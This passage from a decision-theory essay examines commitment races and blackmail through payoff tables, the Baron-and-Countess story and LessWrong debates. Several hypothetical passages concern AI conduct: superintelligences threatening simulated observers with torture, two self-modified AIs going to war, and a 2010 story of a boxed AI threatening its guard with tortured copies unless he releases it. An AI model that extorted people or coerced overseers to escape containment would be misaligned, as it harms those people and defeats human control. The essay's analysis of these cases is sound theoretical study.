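This gives "first" a clear meaning, but it weakens the view that whoever commits first has priority. The Baron's announcement works only if the Countess would make an exception on hearing it, even if she had never thought about blackmail before. So the order in which they committed can't show that she ought to make the exception.

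Time does matter in another way. As one of the readers pointed out, nobody knows everything their own code will do. The Baron has to work out how he would behave before he can be sure he will carry out his threat, and the Countess has to find this out before it can affect her. Both calculations take time, so one of them may finish first even if their code settled everything long ago.

### What "first" means between agents who predict each other

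Kokotajlo's account of "first" in *The Commitment Races problem* builds on this idea. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own timeline. At any point, a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. So the Baron's commitment comes before the Countess's if he made his without knowing about hers, and she knew about his when she made hers.

This order can be the reverse of calendar order. Suppose that on Monday the Baron considers binding himself, but he knows the Countess well enough to predict that she will go to the hypnotist on Friday and become a committed refuser whatever he does, so he drops the plan. Her commitment came first, although she made it four days after his decision. If he had bound himself on Monday without giving her any thought, and she had heard about it on Wednesday, his commitment would have come first.

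If the threatener and the refuser each commit without knowing about the other, neither commitment is first, so the view does not settle which side has priority when their commitments conflict.

Some cases fall in between, with each side having some idea of what the other will do. The Baron might think the Countess will probably bind herself, while she thinks he will probably bind himself, and each may have formed this opinion partly by guessing the other's. Kokotajlo's definition doesn't settle whose commitment is first in such a case, and perhaps neither is. Agents who are good at predicting each other could often end up in this position, because the better they predict, the less either can claim to have decided in ignorance of the other.

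An agent can also try to avoid learning what the other side has committed to. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it, so a driver in Chicken can defend himself by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment. The driver commits to acting on what he already believes, in the hope that the other driver will notice the blindfold and swerve. Two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to be looking can still crash.

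### Why agents hurry

Kokotajlo thinks consequentialists are prone to commitment races because they are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control the other.

The Countess has as much reason to hurry as the Baron. If she spends a month studying the Barons, she may discover that one is already committed to his threat, and if she is a consequentialist, she will pay him. If she commits to refusing before she looks, any Baron who studies her later will learn that she won't pay. In the discussion below his essay, Kokotajlo says that he meant to cover commitments that protect against exploitation as well as those that exploit others. Both work best if the agent makes them before thinking about what everyone else will do.

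A reader suggested that the race was really for knowledge, and that more capable agents would usually win it, but Kokotajlo disagreed. Suppose an agent knows nothing about you and commits to a plan that favours it, with war as the alternative. If you are a coward and know enough to see this coming, you will go along with the plan. If you had known less, and the agent had realised this, it would have had no reason to expect you to give way.

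In ordinary life, concern for reputation helps people resist threats. Even a consequentialist schoolchild will keep his lunch money if handing it over would bring the bully back every day. But Kokotajlo thinks the first to commit can have an advantage even when people meet repeatedly. Roughly, under the folk theorem in game theory, almost any arrangement can be stable between players who keep meeting, provided they expect to be punished for departing from it. If everyone starts out expecting the Baron to punish any departure from the arrangement he likes best, he will get that arrangement. Kokotajlo concedes that the theorem allows for this outcome but doesn't prove that the first to commit will win.

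Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does.

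Commitments made in a hurry can be disastrous even if nobody meant to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying when another agent demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give it, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

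Both solutions are standard ways to define a fair division. The Nash solution makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing $10, and Anna has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum, which is $3.33 for Anna and $6.67 for Ben. If Anna has committed to the Nash solution and Ben to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their claims add up to $11.67, and each considers the other a bully.

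One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and commit itself to something better. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee it. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to be rushed in this way would fall for many other bad arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anybody. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it.

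One of his readers thought that agents able to truly bind themselves would be very reluctant to do so, because they would lose the freedom to respond to what they learned later. Kokotajlo agreed that every agent has to weigh this loss against the benefits of committing early, but objected that the race makes each agent commit earlier than they would all have chosen together.

### Updatelessness

An updateless agent, of the kind Wei Dai proposed, has a different way of binding itself. When an ordinary Countess discovers that the Baron is bound, she decides what to do given that fact, whereas an updateless Countess considers what she would have wanted herself to do in this case before she knew whether she would ever meet a Baron, or what sort of Baron he would be. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging for the same reason, because before the toss, paying on tails looked like a cheap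 way to qualify for the large sum on heads.

The mayor's hypnotist had to implant a separate suggestion for each of the mayor's commitments, but an agent that becomes updateless fixes what it will do in every situation it could meet, including many it has never considered. Kokotajlo therefore describes going updateless as making a bunch of commitments all at once. He thinks consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible, for the same reasons they hurry to make single commitments.

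How good any of these commitments is depends on what the agent believed when making it. Suppose the Countess becomes updateless at sixteen, when she is certain that nobody would ever bind himself for gain. She therefore believes that any committed Baron became committed by accident, so her best policy is to pay them all. At thirty, she meets a Baron with a receipt from the hypnotist, which shows that he bound himself deliberately. She pays him too, because she chose her policy when she considered such Barons impossible. If she had thought them merely unlikely, her policy could have included refusing them.

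Kokotajlo points out that an updateless agent can be both a bully and a coward. Its best policy is to make demands of agents that it expects, when it becomes updateless, to study it and give in. But it may do best to give in to agents that it believes have already committed themselves to demands. What the agent had learned before it bound itself still matters, but now the same cutoff date applies to all its later encounters.

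One of Kokotajlo's readers thought there was no need to hurry to make commitments. When an updateless agent meets a blackmailer, it can use the intelligence it has now to ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of him in advance. It could then have the benefits of committing early without having to decide in ignorance.

Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what "the intelligence it has now" should include. The Countess now knows that committed Barons exist and that she faces one. If she imagines an earlier self who knew all this, that self will decide to pay, but if she takes away too much of her knowledge, the imagined self will make foolish commitments. Kokotajlo recalled several proposals for how much knowledge to include and thought that they all failed in some way, though he had not worked on the question for some time.

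When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to this, though he admits he has no clear example of what would have gone wrong.

### Whether the agent who thinks less should win

Yudkowsky's complaint that commitment races favour the less capable agent rests on a more general principle, that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. He also thinks that describing the race as a contest to use less computing power is misleading, since simple decisions need very little. If agents compete over anything, they compete over whose decision comes first in the logical order.

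Wei Dai gave an example in which extra computing power seems to do harm. Two agents who reason alike play the prisoner's dilemma. As long as neither can calculate what the other will do, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. If one becomes able to simulate the other exactly, it will know the other's choice and have no reason to cooperate, so it defects. The other expects this and defects too, and both do worse. Dai wasn't sure that his updateless theory would lead to this result, which depends on how the agent reasons about the mathematical consequences of its choices.

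Simulating the other agent harms the simulator because the other agent expects it to act on what it learns. If the Baron expected the Countess to pay once she heard he was bound, she is in the same position when she hears it. Yudkowsky can say that an agent who reasons well won't let what it learns change its decision, so other agents will have no reason to exploit its knowledge. This is a good reply if the Baron considered how she would respond before he bound himself. If he didn't, and he is already bound, refusing to pay only adds to her losses.

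One suggestion for slowing the race comes from a 2009 discussion. An agent that decides to think less so that it can commit sooner should expect agents like itself to decide the same, and they will then all commit in ignorance and crash. Agents who know they reason alike therefore have a reason not to rush. But this doesn't protect the Countess from a Baron who reasons quite differently from her.

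### Committing before looking

Kokotajlo also suggested that an agent could keep thinking about bargaining in general while avoiding thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, develops a similar idea for superintelligent AI systems that are too far apart to communicate and can learn about each other only by running simulations.

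The essay opens with a friendly superintelligence that simulates other ways history could have gone. In one simulation it finds a hostile superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. The hostile one has guessed that somebody may be simulating it. It announces that it will one day simulate its observers in return, and will torture them if they aren't making paperclips. Before looking, the observers should have committed themselves to never giving in and to repaying any harm at half strength.

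Both sides can bind themselves before simulating each other, and their commitments may then conflict. According to the essay, this doesn't force anyone to hurry. A superintelligence has to settle its commitments before it simulates the others and before its own thinking becomes too vast for them to simulate. Until then, it can think about bargaining for as long as it likes. If this is right, the agent who thinks less has no advantage, which answers Yudkowsky's complaint.

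The two sides would use this time to choose commitments that are unlikely to clash badly. Suppose they are dividing a pie, and each has committed to claiming 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers another, until both are left with 47 percent. By the same arithmetic, if both claim *d* percent, where *d* is between 50 and about 67, each ends up with 200 − 3*d*. Claims of 55 percent leave each side with 35, and claims of 60 percent leave each with 20.

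The extra half-point is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, one side could claim 70 percent in the hope that the other would claim only 30, and still keep 49 percent if the other claimed 51. With it, the first side keeps only 28 percent, but the side that claimed 51 gets 9 percent instead of 30. A small disagreement about fairness does little damage under this rule, but a large one is nearly as bad as a crash. The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's claims well enough to avoid large disagreements.

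The author soon became less confident, and in a note added on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. It might fail if an agent, while deciding what to commit to, accidentally imagined its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by that opponent. This is a serious worry if being first means binding yourself before you have learned about the other side. To choose a commitment that won't clash with other people's, you have to think about what they are like, and if you do this well, you are already learning what they will do.

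Three days later, the author described a second flaw as potentially fatal. Before looking at anybody, an agent could add an exception to its commitments. It would give in to opponents who had made themselves unyielding before realising that it would make this exception. Nobody could deliberately exploit the exception, since it applies only to those who didn't know about it. The Countess has a similar reason for paying the Baron who was hit by a branch. But if agents make this exception, an opponent can still win by binding itself in ignorance, and the race may start again. The author now defends the pie rule mainly as a way to keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

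A reply to the essay defended refusal on the familiar ground that it punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding, and added that schemers can't pass as innocent for long. People may at first assume that unyielding opponents are innocent, but the more schemers exploit this assumption, the less accurate it becomes, until everyone suspects and refuses all of them.

The author thought this might be right, but saw a difficulty. Refusal can discourage schemers only if they have some idea that it is coming, and a simple agent can't simulate a much more complex one. The author tentatively answered that a complex mind may make its decisions using simpler procedures, some of which a simple agent could imagine. But in that case the simple agent had some idea of the complex one when it bound itself, and it is no longer clear which of them committed first.

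## The view that neither side has priority

When it isn't clear who committed first, the order of their commitments can't tell the Baron and the Countess which of them should give way. A defender of refusal would say that the Countess still has the better reason for her commitment. Someone who thinks that neither side has priority replies that the Baron can give the same reason for his. This symmetry argument runs as follows:

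1. The Countess has a reason to bind herself to refuse, because a Baron who sees her commitment and adapts to it will leave her alone.
2. The Baron has a reason to bind himself to threaten, because a Countess who sees his commitment and adapts to it will pay.
3. Each reason depends on the other person adapting, and neither of them has better grounds than the other for expecting this.
4. If their reasons are equally good, good reasoning can't require one of them to adapt and not the other.
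5. So neither commitment has priority.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the Countess has better grounds than the Baron. Defenders of refusal say that Barons would stop binding themselves if Countesses always refused, but Countesses would also stop binding themselves if Barons always revealed the affair anyway. If this reasoning means the Countess should refuse a committed Baron, it also means the Baron should carry out his threat against a committed Countess.

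*Game theory of nuclear prisoner's dilemma* describes a threatener who reasons this way. He plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which he can also threaten the other player with nuclear weapons, and he demands that the other player cooperate while he betrays them. One of his opponents, Defection Rock, always betrays and can't give in. The threatener is willing to bomb the occasional rock to show everyone that turning yourself into one won't save you, so that his other victims keep surrendering. He says he has turned the game into Hawk/Dove, another name for Chicken, and that he is himself a rock that always plays Hawk.

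This is the counterpart of Samin's advice about stones with "Threat" written on them. The man with the bombs wants fewer stones that refuse, just as Samin wants fewer that threaten.

Even the exception for accidents has a counterpart. Suppose a branch falls on the Countess's head and leaves her unable to give in. Revealing the affair would cost the Baron 100 and discourage no one from becoming like her, so he would do well to exempt such women when he chooses his commitment. He would still include women who had been to the hypnotist, and they would then have a reason to fake a head injury.

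### Commitments to ignore commitments

The story of the mayor and the crime boss comes from a question on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Can a pre-commitment to not give in to blackmail be …*, which presents the symmetry as a regress. The mayor commits to ignoring threats, and the crime boss commits to ignoring the mayor's commitment. The poster asks whether the mayor could then act as if he had been committed all along to ignoring the crime boss's commitment. If so, the crime boss could act as if he had committed to ignoring that one, and neither side's commitment would ever be final.

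Someone suggested in reply that anyone who might become mayor could commit years ahead to never opening a video from the crime boss. But the crime boss could commit to publishing whether or not the mayor has watched it.

The regress ends quickly. If the crime boss binds himself to threaten and publish whatever the mayor has bound himself to do, his commitment already covers every commitment the mayor could add. The mayor can likewise bind himself to refuse whatever the crime boss has done. Neither man gains anything from further commitments, and if both have made these, the mayor refuses and the crime boss publishes.

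Extra layers matter only when a commitment has exceptions. If the mayor pays only people who didn't choose their hypnosis, the crime boss can look for somebody to hypnotize him without asking him first, and the mayor can then narrow the exception. Each change helps the side that made it only until the other side responds.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer studied such commitments formally in *Commitment and Extortion* (2007). They included commitments about other people's commitments, such as a promise to punish anyone who commits himself in a certain way. These can achieve more than commitments about actions alone in a game with three players, but they add nothing in a game with two. Nobody commits after the second player, so he can only commit himself to an action, and the first player's commitment about the second's commitment is just a commitment about that action.

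This result depends on the players committing one after the other. Harrenstein and colleagues assume a fixed order because conditional commitments can otherwise contradict each other. Suppose Clara has committed to going to a party if David goes and staying at home if he doesn't. David has committed to going if Clara stays at home and staying at home if she goes. Whatever happens, one of them will have broken a commitment. If David has to commit first, Clara can't make her commitment depend on his in this way, and the contradiction disappears. But Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances outside the model determine who commits first, and they don't try to explain how.

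### The mayor and the crime boss as programs

One person who answered the LessWrong question thought the puzzle would disappear if we stopped talking about blackmail. Their answer replaces the two men with programs that each output 0 or 1. The crime boss's program outputs 1 to blackmail the mayor and 0 to leave him alone. The mayor's program outputs 1 to give in and 0 to refuse. There are five cases.

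| Crime boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if the mayor would respond with 1, otherwise 0 | Outputs 0 if it finds that the crime boss is running this program | Both output 0 |
| Always outputs 1 | Not specified | Not determined |
| Always outputs 1 | Outputs 0 against the conditional program in the first row, otherwise 1 | Both output 1 |
| Always outputs 1 | Always outputs 0 | Crime boss outputs 1, mayor outputs 0 |
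| Runs the mayor's program, then responds | Runs the crime boss's program, then responds | Neither program ever stops |

In the first case, the crime boss is a responsive threatener, and he backs down. The second case is the video's story, in which we know what the crime boss will do but not how the mayor makes decisions. According to the answer, there is no paradox once we notice this gap. The next two cases fill it. In the third, the mayor is a selective refuser, and he pays. In the fourth, he is a committed refuser, and neither man backs down. In the fifth, each program waits for the other.

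The mayor's program in the third case is easy to fool because it checks for the exact text of another program. Harrenstein and colleagues mention earlier work by Tennenholtz that also compares programs by their text, since no general method can decide whether two differently written commitments are equivalent. Suppose a responsive crime boss adds a meaningless line to his program. The text no longer matches, so the mayor's program outputs 1. The crime boss, who would have backed down if the mayor had refused, sees this and sends his demand.

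The fifth case can't last, because real agents would eventually stop simulating each other and choose something. Suppose each program stops simulating after a set time and outputs a default, which is 1 for the crime boss and 0 for the mayor. This leads back to the earlier cases, and a program that stops before the other wins. If the crime boss's program stops first, the mayor's program gets its answer and outputs 1, so the mayor pays. If the mayor's program stops first, the crime boss backs down. If both stop at the same moment, the two men collide.

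From these cases, the commenter concluded that a commitment to blackmail and a commitment to refuse blackmail are logically symmetric, because it is arbitrary what the 0s and 1s stand for. When the questioner asked whether this meant that nobody can protect himself from blackmail by committing, the commenter said no, because anyone who could prove that commitments never protect the mayor could swap the labels and prove that they always do. In the first case, the mayor has the more sophisticated program and the crime boss backs down, but we could just as easily give it to the crime boss.

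This is right about the programs, but relabelling them can't settle what a rational mayor should do. We could also write the prisoner's dilemma with 0s and 1s, and the choice of which number stood for betrayal would be just as arbitrary. Betrayal would still be the rational choice under standard game theory, because each player gets more by betraying whatever the other does. So to show that neither side has priority, we also have to check that the payoffs don't favour one side's commitment.

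### Three policies on each side

We can check this by giving the Baron and the Countess three policies each. The Baron can choose never to threaten, to threaten only when he expects her to pay, or to commit to threatening. The Countess can pay everyone, refuse selectively, or refuse everyone. As before, we assume that each side can see the other's policy. The nine pairings give the following results, using the payoffs from *The Blackmail Equation* with the Baron's listed first.

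| | Pays everyone | Refuses selectively | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Responsive | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Committed | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Five of the nine pairings are unstable, because at least one person would gain by changing policy. If the Baron never threatens and the Countess pays everyone or refuses selectively, he can gain 10 by committing himself. If he is responsive and she pays everyone, she can save 10 by refusing him. If he is responsive and she refuses selectively, he can gain 10 by committing himself. If both have committed themselves, either would gain by changing policy, he by 100 and she by 90.

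The other four pairings are stable, but they produce only two outcomes. In two of them, the Baron is a committed threatener and the Countess pays him, either because she pays everyone or because she makes an exception for committed threateners. In the other two, she refuses everyone and he leaves her alone, either because he never threatens anybody or because he can see that it wouldn't work. These last two Barons behave the same way as long as she keeps refusing, but if she became less strict, only the one who responds to her policy would threaten her.

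Chicken also has a stable arrangement in which both drivers choose at random and sometimes crash. Here, even when both sides can choose their policies at random, there are only two stable outcomes. Either the Baron always commits and the Countess always pays, or he never commits and she loses nothing. If there is any chance that he is committed, she does better to refuse selectively than to refuse everyone, so she never refuses everyone, and he then does best by always committing. If there is no chance that he is committed, she must be refusing everyone at least one time in eleven, since otherwise he would gain by committing.

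If one of them visibly chooses first, that person picks the outcome. The Countess would refuse everyone, and the Baron would commit himself.

This holds well beyond blackmail. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that in any two-player game where players can make their commitments conditional on each other's actions, committing first never makes a player worse off than committing second. The proof works whichever player we call the threatener, but it requires that there be only two players. In their three-player example, two of the players want exactly the same things. One of these allies gets 1 if he commits first, but 2 if he commits last and his ally commits first, because the ally is in a better position to threaten the third player.

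The commitments also have to be conditional. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to playing rock will lose to paper, whereas one who can commit to "whatever you play, I will play what beats it" will win. In the blackmail case, the Baron and the Countess need different kinds of commitment. She can protect herself with a plain commitment never to pay. He has to commit to revealing the affair if she doesn't pay and to keeping silent if she does. She would have no reason to pay if he were committed to revealing it whatever she did, and nothing to fear if he were committed to silence. So if people can make only unconditional commitments, the Countess can protect herself but the Baron can't make an effective threat. The LessWrong answer leaves out this difference because it represents each commitment as a single digit.

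The table is also lopsided, because the Countess gets 0 whatever her policy is if the Baron makes no threat. People disagree about whether this gives either of them an advantage. But the table has two stable outcomes, and the policies in each are best responses to each other, so we can't use that criterion to choose between them.

### Two rules against compromise

Defenders of refusal could say that a rational Countess keeps to a rule against letting people exploit her, even when breaking it would leave her better off, and so isn't looking for a best response. Kokotajlo's imagined agent, which refuses to act when it sees strong signs of exploitation, follows a rule of this kind.

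One of his readers doubted that this would work reliably, for the reason DiGiovanni gives in his essay. The constraint works well only against people who adapt to it, and exploiters may also adopt a rule against compromising. An exploiter may even refuse to revise his beliefs about whom he will meet, in case the new beliefs make him easier to pressure.

Kokotajlo replied that the constraint doesn't assume anything about other people. He says exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can exploit a rock, or an agent that never gives in to threats. An opponent may still do terrible things to such an agent, but won't gain by it. Someone who cares only about results will adopt the constraint only if few enough of the people he expects to meet are already committed to hurting him unless he surrenders. Someone who also values justice for its own sake may want it anyway.

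The reader accepted this but thought it trivially true that people who never concede to bullies don't get exploited. The difficulty is the damage done when a threat is carried out. The reader also disagreed with Yudkowsky's description of committed agents as idiots. The Baron gains nothing when he reveals the affair and loses 100, but he is carrying out a commitment that looked profitable when he made it. The Countess is doing the same when she refuses him and loses 100.

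Kokotajlo agreed that people who want to protect themselves have the same reason to commit first as people who want to exploit others. He suspected that various factors favour fairness over brinkmanship, but was far from confident that together they solve the problem. The reader was more doubtful that fairness would win, but thought that commitments to carry out pointless harm were probably rare, because only an agent with unusually extreme values and little to lose would want to make one.

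This reply makes it harder to defend refusal by calling it a principle. If the Countess may have a rule that she follows even when it hurts her, so may the Baron, and we can't call hers better unless we can say why without assuming that he will adapt to it. We may well think his rule is wicked, but he could agree and still ask why a rational person in his position would give it up.

### Shaping the other side's reasons

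Another of Kokotajlo's readers applied the argument to Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing demands for more than $5 out of $10. Yudkowsky's opponent could respond one level higher up, by punishing Yudkowsky according to how far his idea of fairness is from the opponent's. If Yudkowsky adapted to the punishment, he would change his mind about $5 being the fair share.

The Baron can do this when the Countess refuses only some of the time. Suppose she pays just under ten times in eleven, so that a Baron who always carries out his threat can't profit. He could instead commit to revealing the affair after slightly more than one in ten of her refusals. Refusing would still cost her slightly more than 10 on average, so she would do better to pay. But a refusal would now cost him about 10 on average instead of 100, and if she kept paying at the same rate, he would gain about 8.2 per threat. To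 deter him again, she would have to refuse slightly more than half the time.

If they both settle on these numbers, she loses slightly more than 10 on average from each threat, and he loses slightly more than he gains. She would have done a little better by always paying, and he would have done a little better by leaving her alone. The harm is much smaller than when they both commit completely, but each has now given the other a reason to back down, and it still isn't clear who should.

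The reader thought that everyone has to choose between trying to shape the other person's incentives, in case he is going to adapt to you, and adapting to him, in case he has already anticipated you. Which is wiser depends on what you believed about other people when you started. A young superintelligence that thinks most others will simulate it and adapt to whatever they find has a good reason to be stubborn.

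As Yudkowsky described the reader's version of the game, each player picks a level of sophistication, and whoever picks the higher level gets $9. He denied that clever agents would play it. He expects agents above some minimum level of intelligence to behave so that nobody gains by being more sophisticated than them. If he met someone foolish enough to play this way, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the other player picked.

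The reader agreed that most superintelligences probably wouldn't play for levels so crudely, and that they could behave as Yudkowsky describes. But it is unclear why we should expect them to. Yudkowsky's condition that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, and agents who started with different beliefs may not share it. Refusing a stubborn player hurts him, but it also costs the refuser the $1 he could have had.

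Another participant in the discussion thought the dispute might depend on whether all superintelligent agents would end up making decisions in the same way, and expect each other to. If so, they could agree on an outcome without a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are in the same position, so mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to agree on. But one player could still insist on tossing a biased coin that usually lets him betray the other, and that leaves the other only slightly better off on average than if both had betrayed. When the players' positions differ, as with blackmail, several outcomes may look fair. The same participant noted that well-informed people still disagree about what counts as winning in decision theory's standard puzzles, and took this as evidence that agents might not converge.

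This seems to me the most important weakness in Yudkowsky's case, but it doesn't refute him.

He could be right that good reasoners would converge, and the symmetry argument gives no reason to think they would converge on paying. It shows only that the payoffs and the logic of commitment allow them to converge on either of two outcomes.

### Unequal opponents

Two people can face the same two stable outcomes even if they aren't equally matched. The person who asked the LessWrong question gave the crime boss and the mayor different payoffs from the Baron and the Countess. If the mayor gives in, he loses 10 and the crime boss gains 20. If the mayor refuses and the crime boss publishes, the mayor loses 100 and the crime boss loses 1. With these payoffs, the nine pairings still have the same two stable outcomes, and whoever visibly commits first still chooses between them.

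But the crime boss is in a much stronger position than the Baron. The Baron needs the Countess to pay more than ten times in eleven, so a few refusals deter him. The crime boss profits if the mayor pays more than one time in 21, so the mayor has to refuse at least 95 percent of the time to deter him. If they both commit without knowing about each other, the crime boss loses 1 and the mayor loses 100, so the crime boss can take that risk far more often than the mayor can.

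The two sides can also differ in number and history. A crime boss should expect to lose by binding himself if almost every mayor has already been to the hypnotist, and so should a mayor surrounded by crime bosses who are already bound. Kokotajlo thinks history somewhat favours refusal, because people and AI systems don't start out as pure consequentialists. They have probably picked up defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training, and bullies who expect this have less reason to commit themselves.

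The commenter who rewrote the story as programs also guessed, with much less confidence, what two very advanced agents would do. They would know that they reason alike, like someone playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of himself, and that logic favours neither of them. So they might look for a compromise. If each could blackmail the other equally well, they could give each other what they wanted whenever this raised their average value. If only one could blackmail the other, the commenter could think of nothing better than meeting halfway, with the stronger agent making half the threats it could and the weaker one always giving in.

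For the Baron and the Countess, this would mean an average gain of 5 for him and an average loss of 5 for her. The commenter disliked this result and could only hope that the better side would happen to be the stronger one. But it isn't clear that the Baron and the Countess would have to accept it. The midpoint between the two stable outcomes is one possible compromise, but a Baron who would lose 100 in a collision has less reason to insist on it than a crime boss who would lose 1.

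## Whether the no-threat situation favours one side

If they met halfway, the Countess would lose 5 that she would have kept if the Baron had left her alone. Defenders of refusal think this matters. In the symmetry argument, the Baron leaving her alone and her paying him are stable outcomes with equal standing, but the first is also how things stood before anyone thought of blackmail.

The disagreement came up in 2010, when readers of LessWrong discussed a story about an AI locked in a computer. The AI tells its guard that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture them. One reader answered that he would always press the reset button, so an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would see no point in the threat. "Two can play that game," wrote another, and announced a commitment to decide whether to blackmail people without regard to how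 each would respond. Someone replied that binding yourself never to give in to blackmail differs in kind from binding yourself to blackmail people on whom it doesn't work, because the second commitment fails to achieve what you want.

The reply is right about a single encounter. A Baron who threatens a committed refuser loses 100 and gets nothing for it. But he bound himself so that other women would pay, and his loss when he meets a committed refuser is a consequence of that. The Countess's commitment has the same weakness, since refusing a committed Baron leaves her 90 worse off than paying him. If she achieved her purpose anyway because she never paid, then a Baron whose purpose is to punish every refusal has achieved his purpose too.

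If the two commitments differ, then, the difference must lie elsewhere. Defenders of refusal have argued that making a threat takes effort, that the threatener loses something when the threat fails, and that the situation in which nobody makes a threat has special status.

### Doing nothing

The Countess can refuse by doing nothing, whereas the Baron has to do something to threaten her. A reader of Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), a LessWrong essay, thought inaction seems special because anything else, such as blowing up your car, takes time, money or effort.

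Sending the demand takes some effort, but this makes little difference. Suppose it costs the Baron 1. He then gains 9 if the Countess pays and loses 101 if she refuses, so he has to be about 92 percent sure of being paid, rather than 91, for the demand to be worth sending. The game still has two stable outcomes as long as sending the demand costs him less than 10.

The side that has to act can also be changed easily. In another of Armstrong's stories, the Baron gives his love letters from the Countess to an assistant, with orders to publish them unless she hands over a priceless vase. The Baron then doesn't have to do anything more to carry out his threat. When a servant breaks the vase, the assistant publishes the letters as instructed. Or suppose the Countess's bank pays the Baron every month until she cancels the payments, so that she has to act to refuse. It would be strange if a banking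 arrangement changed which of them had priority.

Inaction doesn't make anyone a committed refuser either. A Countess who has never thought about blackmail will pay a threat-fulfiller when his letter arrives. She has to go to the hypnotist to commit herself to refusing, just as he does to commit himself to carrying out his threats.

### What a failed threat costs

A Baron who threatens a committed refuser ends up worse off than if he had done nothing. The economist Daniel Ellsberg built his account of threats around this sort of loss. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a lecture he gave in 1959, he observes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational. The threatener has to make the victim believe him enough to comply.

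But the Baron also has to believe that the Countess will refuse, because she gives up 90 when she refuses a Baron who is sure to reveal the affair. Neither has to be very convincing. She will pay if she thinks he is more than 10 percent likely to carry out the threat, and he will leave her alone if he thinks she is more than about 9 percent likely to refuse.

The crime boss and the mayor are less evenly matched. The boss loses only 1 by publishing, so he is much harder to deter than the Baron, and his threat is easier to believe. An argument based on each side's losses therefore favours whoever has less to lose, which may well be the threatener.

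The Baron can guarantee himself 0 by never threatening anyone, but the most the Countess can guarantee herself is −10, by being willing to pay. Only the Baron could have kept them both at 0 without the other's help, which is a good reason to blame him for what follows. It is a weaker reason to think he should have been the one to give way, because either of them would lose 10 by giving way. He would get 0 instead of 10, and she would get −10 instead of 0.

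Whether we describe his 10 as a missed gain and hers as a loss depends on where we put zero. Adding the same number to all of one person's payoffs doesn't change that person's choices, so we can subtract 10 from each of the Baron's payoffs and add 10 to each of the Countess's. The Baron's payoffs come first.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs after moving zero |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
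| He threatens and she pays | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he reveals the affair | −100, −100 | −110, −90 |

With the new numbers, paying looks normal, and a Countess who refuses seems to be holding out for an extra 10. Yet both sides have exactly the same reasons for acting as before, so any special standing the no-threat situation has must come from something other than the payoffs.

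### What both sides recognise as normal

The no-threat situation may be special because both sides can recognise it. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out to all of them, which is known as a Schelling point. One of Nesov's readers suggested that we call it blackmail when somebody threatens to make us worse off than we would be at an existing Schelling point, and that our outrage serves as a commitment to punish the threatener. Most people have no dealings with most other people, so the Schelling point is usually to do nothing.

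This argument has an advantage over the other two because it starts from the fact that there are two stable outcomes and gives a way to choose between them. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but once everyone expects it, each driver has a good reason to do it. Similarly, if Barons and Countesses all regard being left alone as normal, a Baron should expect refusal, and a Countess can commit to refusing without much fear of meeting a Baron who has committed to threatening.

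The argument supports refusal only where people have these expectations. In a town where shopkeepers have paid the crime boss for three generations, everybody would expect a new shopkeeper to pay, and if he refused, he would be the one departing from the Schelling point.

People who agree about the facts may still disagree about what is normal. The same reader imagined a man who will save a drowning child only if you give him $1,000. This feels like blackmail, although he is only threatening to do nothing. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people and feel blackmailed.

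### Defining the default

Nesov wanted to know whether blackmail is a basic concept in decision theory or just a name for situations that make us indignant. He began by defining it relative to a default, which is what would happen if the other person did nothing strategic. You are blackmailed if somebody's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for him. In ordinary trade, your options are better for you than the default.

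By the time you are deciding whether to pay, you know that the default isn't going to happen, so he couldn't see why it should affect your decision. Yet without the default, he couldn't distinguish threats from trade, and somebody could claim to be doing you a favour by not blowing up your car. Nesov guessed that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind advises you not to cooperate, for reasons you can't see. If so, a rule against giving in to blackmail relies mostly on intuition to identify blackmail.

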